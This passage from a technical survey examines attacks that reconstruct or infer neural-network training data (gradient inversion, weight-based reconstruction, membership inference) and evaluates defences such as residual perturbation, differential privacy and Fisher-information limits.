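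In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested whether a server that follows the protocol could reconstruct images by matching gradients. They tried this on modern image networks, including residual networks, vision transformers and object detectors. Even with one image per update, they found that reconstruction "appears improbable" in networks set up as practitioners would use them. The attacks failed on all three detectors under normal training, and the smallest became vulnerable only when its normalisation layers ran in inference mode.

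Valadi and colleagues studied only images, and they excluded servers that tamper with the network and attackers who have a generator trained on similar images. The restriction to images matters for hospitals, whose records are often tables. In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project was not extended. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular records, though again from their two-layer network. The authority's concern was therefore reasonable, even if image classifiers mostly resist such attacks.

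None of these methods reverses a residual block. The training data leak because an update depends directly on the few scans that produced it.

### Reconstructing scans from the final weights

An attacker who has only the hospital's published weights has a harder task, because the weights combine the effects of all 50,000 scans. Some reconstruction is still possible because of how training ends. When certain networks train until they classify every example correctly and with growing confidence, their weights θ approach a special form. For two categories with labels y of +1 and −1, it is

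θ = Σ λᵢ · yᵢ · ∇Φ(xᵢ),

where Φ(xᵢ) is the network's output for training example xᵢ, ∇Φ(xᵢ) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, and the λᵢ are zero or positive. Only the examples nearest the boundary between the two categories have a positive λ. The attacker searches for images and values of λ that satisfy the equation, since the real training examples do so.

Other sets of images may satisfy the same condition. Take a linear classifier with two weights, whose output is θ · x and whose gradient is therefore x. Suppose the final weights are (1, 0). They could have come from the single example (1, 0) with λ = 1, or from (1, 1) and (1, −1) with λ = 0.5 each, all labelled +1. Each example lies at the same distance from the boundary, so both sets are valid. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) assumes an attacker who does not know how many examples there were, so the attacker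 could not tell from the weights which set was used for training.

More weights give the attacker more equations. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports that reconstruction improved as the network got wider in an experiment with 100 training examples. The first attack of this kind, in 2022, recovered dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training images. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), all such attacks have been limited to training sets of at most a few thousand examples and to simple networks, mostly without convolutions. The hospital's classifier is far outside that range.

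Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers*, train a generator using only the classifier, without its training data. The generator learns to produce images that the classifier labels confidently, that keep their label after small changes, and that would barely change the classifier's weights if it were trained on them. Training examples tend to have all three properties, but other images can too, so the method produces images that look like the training data but are not guaranteed to be copies. The classifiers were small, and the images were at most 32 by 32 pixels.

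### Extraction from generative models

Generative models can memorise individual training examples and reproduce them almost word for word or pixel for pixel. An attacker usually prompts the model with part of the training data, such as an example's caption or opening words, and draws many samples. Many nearly identical samples suggest that the model is reproducing a memorised example. Examples that appeared many times in the training data are the most likely to be reproduced.

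The hospital's classifier cannot leak in this way because it outputs three scores, not scans. The risk would arise if the hospital trained a generator to produce artificial X-rays to share in place of real ones. Even with an invertible generator such as Glow, whether a new image copies a training example depends on what the model has memorised.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means determining whether a particular record was in the training set. The attacker already has the record and does not need to reconstruct it, but the answer can still be sensitive. If the hospital had trained its classifier only on scans from a tuberculosis clinic, anyone who found that a person's scan was in the training set would learn that the person had attended the clinic.

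The attack exploits the fact that networks are often more confident about examples they have trained on. Tao and colleagues use a standard version:

1. Train a "shadow" network, a stand-in for the target, on data like the target's training data, and keep some of that data out of training.
2. Record the shadow network's three highest category probabilities for each example, along with whether the example was in its training set.
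3. Train a small attack network to tell the two groups apart from those probabilities.
4. Apply the attack network to the target's probabilities for the record in question.

They score the attack by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training example above a randomly chosen example from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The table shows their results for an ordinary 8-layer residual network, without the noise they propose as a defence. The tissue images are small patches from a breast-cancer dataset.

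| Training data | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100% | 98.8% | 0.514 |
| Breast tissue | 100% | 84.7% | 0.563 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 66.9% | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 30.5% | 0.903 |

The argument from reversibility depends on the form x + g(x). Every row has this form, yet the attack ranges from near guessing to highly successful. Its success rises with overfitting, measured as the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones. This is evidence that the leak comes mainly from how closely the network has fitted its training examples.

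*ImpMIA* connects membership inference to reconstruction from final weights. It searches a pool of candidate images for those that best satisfy the equation for θ, without using the network's scores. This is easier than reconstruction because the attacker only has to choose among existing images.

### Whether reversible networks leak more

The most direct test of the fourth step is *Privacy leakage risk assessment for reversible neural network* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared RevNet and i-RevNet with conventional networks under four attacks. The reversible networks leaked more under membership inference, model inversion and attribute inference, which deduces a sensitive characteristic of a person in the data. They were about as vulnerable as conventional networks to model extraction, in which an attacker builds a copy of the network from its outputs.

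He and colleagues had expected this because a reversible network's input can be computed from its output, which suggested to them that the network retains more information about its training data. But being able to recover an image from its own features does not imply that the weights store more about training images, and none of the four attacks needs to run the network backwards. Reversible networks might leak more because they overfit more, or because features that preserve more of the image give more useful gradients to a model inversion attack. Comparing reversible and conventional networks with the same gap between training and test accuracy would help to separate these explanations.

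The result is a reason for caution about training RevNet or i-RevNet on medical scans. It gives less support to Tao and colleagues' claim about ordinary residual networks, which have no built-in inverse. When Behrmann and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers without a limit on their weights, fixed-point inversion could not reverse them.

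## How noise in the residual blocks limits reconstruction

Tao and colleagues conclude that random noise in the blocks protects the data by removing reversibility. Noise could be a useful defence even if the earlier steps of their argument fail, because it can destroy information that neither an inverse formula nor a trained decoder can restore. How much it destroys depends on how strong it is compared with the features and on how often the attacker sees features from the same input.

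### Residual perturbation

Tao and colleagues call their method residual perturbation. It adds Gaussian noise (random numbers that follow the bell curve) to the output of every block:

y = x + g(x) + γn.

Here n holds an independent random number for each feature, with mean 0 and variance 1, and γ sets the strength of the noise. The network draws new noise every time it runs, both during and after training. The experiments also add noise to the input image, half as strong as the noise in the blocks.

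The matching continuous model is a stochastic differential equation,

dx = F(x, t) dt + γ dB,

where B is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over a time h has mean 0 and variance h. One hundred steps of 0.01 each add noise of variance 0.01γ². The variances of independent random numbers add up, so without any correction F the total at t = 1 is γ².

A second version multiplies the noise by the features, y = x + g(x) + γx·n, so large features receive more noise and a feature of exactly zero receives none. If F is zero, the solution of the corresponding equation at t = 1 is x · exp(γB − γ²/2). The exponential is always positive, so every input number keeps its sign and only its size becomes uncertain. In a real block with γ = 1, however, any random number below −1 flips the sign, which happens about 16% of the time. In their privacy proof for this version, Tao and colleagues scale the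 noise as if every feature had at least a fixed minimum size, so that features of zero also receive noise.

### The noisy image demonstration

Tao and colleagues repeated their image demonstration with γ = 1. They ran the picture through 100 noisy steps, tried to reverse them, and found the picture much harder to recover than in the noise-free case. However, each of their reverse steps subtracts a correction and then adds fresh noise of the same strength, which an attacker has no reason to add.

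The cost of the extra noise is easiest to see without the copying rule, so that F is zero and the forward pass adds nothing but noise:

| How the attacker reverses the network | Variance of the error per pixel |
|---|---|
| Adds fresh noise at each step, as in the demonstration | 2 |
| Adds no noise | 1 |
| Adds no noise and averages n releases of the same input | 1/n |

Half the squared error in the first row therefore comes from the reversal. Diffusion models can generate images by running a stochastic equation backwards with fresh noise at every step, but they also include a term that pulls the state towards likely images. The demonstration adds fresh noise without this term.

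How well noise with a variance of 1 hides a picture depends on the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 255, the typical error is one intensity level and the PSNR is 48 decibels, so nobody would notice the noise. If they run from 0 to 1, the PSNR is 0 decibels, which is worse than a plain grey rectangle. The poor recovery in the demonstration suggests a scale closer to the 0 to 1 range. Even then, an attacker who sees 100 releases of one picture can average them to reach 20 decibels. With a single release, the attacker can average neighbouring pixels, which tend to be similar. The mean of a 10 by 10 patch has a noise variance of 0.01, so broad shapes can survive noise that ruins every individual pixel.

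The reconstruction error also depends on the network's own corrections. For dx = ax dt + dB, the attacker divides the features by eᵃ to undo the scaling, and the remaining error has variance (1 − e⁻²ᵃ)/(2a), which is 0.43 for a = 1 and 3.19 for a = −1. The same noise therefore protects inputs less in a network that stretches the differences between them than in one that shrinks those differences.

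Only noise added before the features leave the user's device can hide them from the server. An 8-layer residual network has three blocks, so if a phone runs the first and sends the result, the noise in the other two reduces accuracy without hiding anything from the server. A provider that runs the whole network on its own machines can record the noise or switch it off.

### Results on trained networks

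Tao and colleagues measured membership inference on 8-layer residual networks trained normally, with residual perturbation, or with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (private SGD). Private SGD limits the influence of each training example by shrinking any example's gradient that exceeds a set length and adding noise to the gradients before each update. An attack AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than random guessing.

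| Training data | Normal: AUC, test accuracy | Private SGD | Residual perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.514, 98.8% | 0.507, 97.5% | 0.506, 97.8% |
| Breast tissue | 0.563, 84.7% | 0.503, 82.8% | 0.499, 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.757, 66.9% | 0.512, 62.5% | 0.511, 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.903, 30.5% | 0.516, 28.8% | 0.515, 38.3% |

On three of the four datasets, networks trained with residual perturbation were both harder to attack and more accurate than normally trained ones, which is unusual for a privacy method. This is partly because Tao and colleagues set data aside for the attack and trained each CIFAR network on only 12,500 images. Small training sets encourage overfitting, and noise makes overfitting harder. On CIFAR-10, the noise cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 percentage points to 6.5. They also prove, for a linear version of the network, that multiplicative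 noise reduces the capacity to fit random labels. On MNIST, where there was little overfitting to remove, accuracy fell by one point.

Tao and colleagues weakened the attack by training it on the outputs of a network without noise and then using it against a noisy one, whose confidence scores follow a different pattern. An attacker who knew of the defence would train the stand-in network with the same noise, and could also query the target repeatedly and average its outputs. A well-prepared attacker would therefore probably achieve an AUC above 0.511, although the narrower accuracy gap suggests that some of the improvement is real.

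Tao and colleagues attribute the protection to skip connections, arguing that noise makes the stochastic equation irreversible. They compared two ensembles of five noisy networks on CIFAR-10, which reached 67.5% accuracy with skip connections and 65.3% without. This shows that skip connections help a network tolerate noise, but it is not evidence about privacy because they report only accuracy. They also did not try to recover an input from its features in any of their experiments on trained networks.

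### What the differential privacy guarantee covers

Tao and colleagues also prove that residual perturbation satisfies differential privacy, the property that private SGD provides. A random training procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible results,

P[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ near zero, adding or removing one person's scan changes the probability of any result by at most about 11%, so the trained weights give almost no evidence of whether the scan was in the training data. This guarantee weakens exponentially as ε grows. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) uses a common grading in which ε up to 1 is strong, up to 10 is reasonable and above 10 is weak.

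| Training data | Method | Guaranteed ε | Lower limit on ε from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | Residual perturbation | 1,100 | 0.0036 |
| Breast tissue | Private SGD | 15.8 | 0.0066 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual perturbation | 3,000 | 0.106 |
| CIFAR-10 | Private SGD | 22.3 | 0.156 |

Both private SGD figures fall in the weak grade, since e^15.8 is about 7 million. For residual perturbation, e^1100 is a number with 478 digits, so the inequality rules out practically nothing. The last column gives lower bounds on the true ε, based on how well attacks can distinguish the two training sets. Low values mean that these attacks had little success, and a better attack could raise them. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical figure is far from tight.

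The theorem also rests on assumptions that are hard to check in a trained network. It requires every input to lie within a distance R of zero, and the output of each block, before noise is added, to follow a normal distribution with a mean no longer than G. ReLU outputs are not normally distributed. Tao and colleagues set both R and G to 30. The blocks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each image's features according to the other images in the batch. Replacing one training image therefore changes the gradients of the other images in its batch, which the proof treats as unchanged.

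Even under these assumptions, the guarantee depends on strong noise. The theorem requires

γ > G · √(2Eα / (λε)),

where E is the number of passes through the training data, α is slightly above 1 and λ is below 1. In the tissue experiment E was 100 and γ was 0.5 for the network in the comparison with private SGD. These values satisfy the condition only if ε exceeds 2 · 100 · 30² / 0.5², which is 720,000. The published 1,100 must come from stronger noise or from a tighter calculation than the theorem as printed.

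For multiplicative noise, Tao and colleagues prove a weaker result that protects the training set from someone who sees only the network's predictions. They conclude that no number of queries can reveal which training set the network used, but their proof covers only one noisy prediction. By the rule they use elsewhere for combining private outputs, the privacy loss adds up with each further query.

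Differential privacy in training limits how much the weights reveal about any one training example. Even a stronger guarantee of this kind would not limit what an attacker can learn from the features of a new input. A scan taken after training had no influence on the weights, and its features depend on it as much as they would in any other network. Private training can, however, limit reconstruction of training records. Bourne and Allison derive a minimum error for any attacker who watches the weights change throughout private SGD and knows every other training record. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and a subset of ImageNet, the minimum remained above zero even at values of ε above 10. Their calculation of how much information leaks uses the noise that private SGD adds to gradients, so it does not apply to noise inside the blocks.

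One could instead require differential privacy for the features themselves, so that the features of any two images are nearly indistinguishable. This would also keep the server from classifying the images accurately. In an experiment with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, noise that met this requirement reduced accuracy to 33%, whereas noise chosen to limit reconstruction to the same degree left it at 87.5%.

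### A limit on reconstruction from noisy features

That experiment comes from *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-Preserving Instance Encoding Using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which derives a limit that does concern features. The limit applies to a smooth network that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its output. Fisher information measures how much the distribution of the noisy features shifts when the input changes slightly. If the shift is small compared with the noise, nobody can determine the input precisely.

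Let J be the table of rates at which each feature changes with each of the d input numbers. The average Fisher information per input number is

I = (sum of the squares of all entries of J) / (dσ²).

If an attacker's reconstruction errors average to zero over the noise, the expected MSE is at least 1/I.

In a residual network with very small corrections, the features are nearly a copy of the input. J is then close to the identity matrix, so the sum of squares is about d and the limit is about σ². With pixels from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1, the MSE is at least about 0.01. This corresponds to a PSNR of at most about 20 decibels, or a typical error of at least about 25 intensity levels out of 255. If the network stretches every direction threefold, the MSE limit falls to σ²/9, which raises the maximum PSNR to 29.5 decibels. Training with fixed noise encourages this stretching, because larger features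 are easier to distinguish from the noise. The same γ can therefore give different levels of protection against reconstruction.

Residual perturbation adds noise in every block, while this limit assumes noise only at the end. The limit still applies if we assume the attacker knows the noise values from all earlier blocks, which can only help them. The network then has known random shifts and unknown noise only in the last block, so σ = γ and J describes the whole stack. The limit is conservative because it counts only the last block's noise. For three blocks with no corrections, it uses a variance of γ², while the actual variance is 3γ². The limit also requires smooth layers, so Maeng and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth alternative and max pooling with average pooling.

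#### Attackers who know what images look like

Real attackers do not have to be right on average. Someone who ignores the features and always guesses the average image has an MSE equal to the variance of the pixels, however strong the noise is. Maeng and colleagues therefore derived a second limit for any attacker, averaged over all the images that might occur:

expected MSE ≥ 1 / (average of I + P).

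P measures how much the attacker knows beforehand. If pixels were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, P would be 1/0.25², or 16. For a network that barely stretches its input:

| Noise σ | Limit without prior knowledge | Limit with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0086 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.059 |

When the noise is strong, nearly all of the attacker's accuracy comes from prior knowledge, and the first column greatly overstates the protection. Photographs are far more predictable than independent pixels, so for them P is larger and the limit is lower. The formula also confirms that repeated releases lower the limit, because n observations replace I with nI. Without prior knowledge, the limit falls to σ²/n.

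Maeng and colleagues tested both limits on artificial data with a known distribution. An attack that used no prior knowledge matched the first limit, and one that used it broke the first but not the second. For real images, they had to estimate P from samples. The second limit held on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they blurred the distribution of images with noise of standard deviation 0.25, but it failed on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.01. For ordinary photographs, the second limit is therefore a guide to how noise affects reconstruction, not a guarantee. It is also an average, and pictures with simple shapes and strong contrast leak more than others.

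How much accuracy the noise removes depends heavily on where it is added and on how the network is designed and trained. The next table shows results for an 18-layer residual network that classified 92.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without noise. Maeng and colleagues set 1/I to 10. The improved version trains with noise, compresses the features into fewer channels, and penalises features that are sensitive to the input relative to their size.

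| Split point | Noise simply added | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 10.7% | 74.4% |
| After block 4 | 22.1% | 91.4% |
| After block 6 | 78.5% | 92.4% |

A figure of 10 means that the noise hides the fine detail and the attacker depends mostly on prior knowledge, which can be enough to reveal a lot. It does not mean that attackers had an MSE of at least 10, because guessing the average image gives a much lower MSE on any usual pixel scale. Maeng and colleagues also used a diffusion model as the attacker, on noisy images instead of a network's features. At 1/I of about 50, it turned a noisy picture of a white car on a red background into a picture with the same colors but a different design of car, so a limit on pixel error does not prevent an attacker from learning what a picture shows.

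### Directions the network discards

Maeng and colleagues' limit on reconstruction error shrinks to zero as the noise does, even for a network that discards most of the image by pooling. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) corrects this by treating each direction of the input separately. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, the features carry Fisher information of 99 about one and 0 about the other, and prior knowledge contributes 1 for each. The older limit adds up the information and gives 2/(99 + 0 + 1 + 1), or 0.02. The newer one averages the separate errors, (1/100 + 1/1)/2, and gives 0.505. The newer limit is right here, because the attacker knows one number well and can only guess the other.

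This version also covers networks without noise, provided there are directions in which changing any input leaves the output unchanged. If a network discards different details of different pictures, as networks with ReLUs tend to, averaging over all pictures may leave no such direction, and the limit is again zero. The limit is also zero for a contractive residual block, because its output changes at least slightly with every change in its input. The noise-free limit is therefore of little use for a residual network that keeps the number of features constant, and a useful limit would have to come from noise. Hwang and colleagues extend the limits to perceptual scores such as LPIPS, where they depend on whether the network discards the details that the score measures.

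Other researchers express the same idea through entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025) proves that the smallest achievable MSE grows with the uncertainty that remains about the input given the features, and proposes training networks to increase that uncertainty. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) links how hard an attack is to how much information the features share with the input, and notes that this shared information falls steadily with depth in networks without skip connections. Skip connections cannot restore lost information, since each block can work only with what it receives, but they make it easier for a block to preserve all of it.

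### How defences fell to a stronger attack

Proven limits are rare among defences for features. Most researchers show that a known attack fails and stop there. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems* (2022), showed how little that can mean. They examined three defences:

- adversarial training, in which the device's layers learn to defeat a decoder while still supporting classification;
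- random noise added to the features;
- dropout, which sets a random share of the features to zero.

The attacker can query the device but lacks its weights. The attacker first trains an undefended network on similar images to produce clean features. A second network learns to convert an image's defended features into the clean ones, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. The table shows the SSIM of faces reconstructed from the second block group of a 50-layer residual network.

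| Defence | Ordinary decoder | With cleaned features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.785 | Not needed |
| Adversarial training | 0.370 | 0.618 |
| Noise | 0.289 | 0.500 |
| Dropout of 90% of features | 0.416 | 0.591 |

Adversarial training's protection weakened the most, probably because the device's layers had been trained against one particular decoder and kept much of the picture in a form that this decoder could not use. The attack barely improved reconstruction at the network's first fully connected layer, where the SSIM of defended faces stayed around 0.4. An undefended network scored only 0.452 there, so most of the protection came from the depth of the split.

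Yang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to the features of the first group of layers in a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 82.3%, and the reconstructions still reached an SSIM of 0.839. Noise that large would overwhelm features of ordinary size, so the network, which trained with the noise, probably learned to produce much larger features. Residual perturbation also trains with its noise, so its network could learn to do the same. Batch normalisation restricts the size of each block's correction, but it normally includes a learned scale that can undo this restriction. Measuring the stretching, as the Fisher-information limit requires, would determine how much protection a given γ provides.

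### Defences tested in 2025 and 2026

Attackers with image generators have weakened several defences further. Qiu and colleagues ran their GAN search, with knowledge of the weights, against an 18-layer residual network that classified faces. At the shallowest split, the attack scored 33.1 decibels without a defence, 31.2 against DISCO, which removes selected channels, and 29.1 against a defence that trains the features to resist inversion with a Siamese network (two copies of a network that learn by comparing pairs of inputs). NoPeek, which trains the features to reveal less about the image, reduced the score to 22.4 decibels. This is a typical error of about 19 intensity levels, compared with 6 without a defence, but many faces would remain recognisable. Qiu and colleagues also configured a noise defence, the one closest to residual perturbation, but did not report a result for it. The comparison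 also lacks the accuracy of the defended networks, so it cannot show which defence best balances privacy and accuracy.

Researchers often judge a defence by checking whether a classifier can still deduce a personal attribute from the features, or by estimating the shared information. *TrustCLIP* points out that a diffusion model can still rebuild a revealing picture from features that pass both tests, so it trains its features directly against a diffusion-based attacker. *PrivDFS* (2025) divides the features among several servers so that none has enough to rebuild the image. This works less well against an attacker with many similar images, who can learn to fill in the missing shares, so PrivDFS also trains each share against a diffusion model. Both methods use a stronger attacker than the adversarial training that Yang and colleagues broke, but they have the same weakness, because the features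 learn to resist the attacker used in training and a different one may succeed.

Leggio and colleagues proposed a defence for vision transformers that shuffle their tokens. Their attack had relied on the position signal that the device normally adds to each patch. The defence removes this signal, then retrains the device's blocks one at a time so that the unchanged server model gives the same answers as before. They retrained every part of the attack against the defended model, a test that the membership experiments on residual perturbation did not include.

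With the defence, the SSIM of reconstructions from a classifier stayed below 0.4 at every split point. For the masked autoencoder, it rose from 0.384 after the second block to 0.501 after the eighth, because its training had led it to retain information about where things are. Also training the device's blocks to defeat a network that guesses positions lowered the SSIM after the eighth block to 0.377 and reduced accuracy by one point. On the ordinary classifier, the same addition cut the SSIM after the eighth block from 0.355 to 0.211, but accuracy fell from 81.3% to 68.4%.
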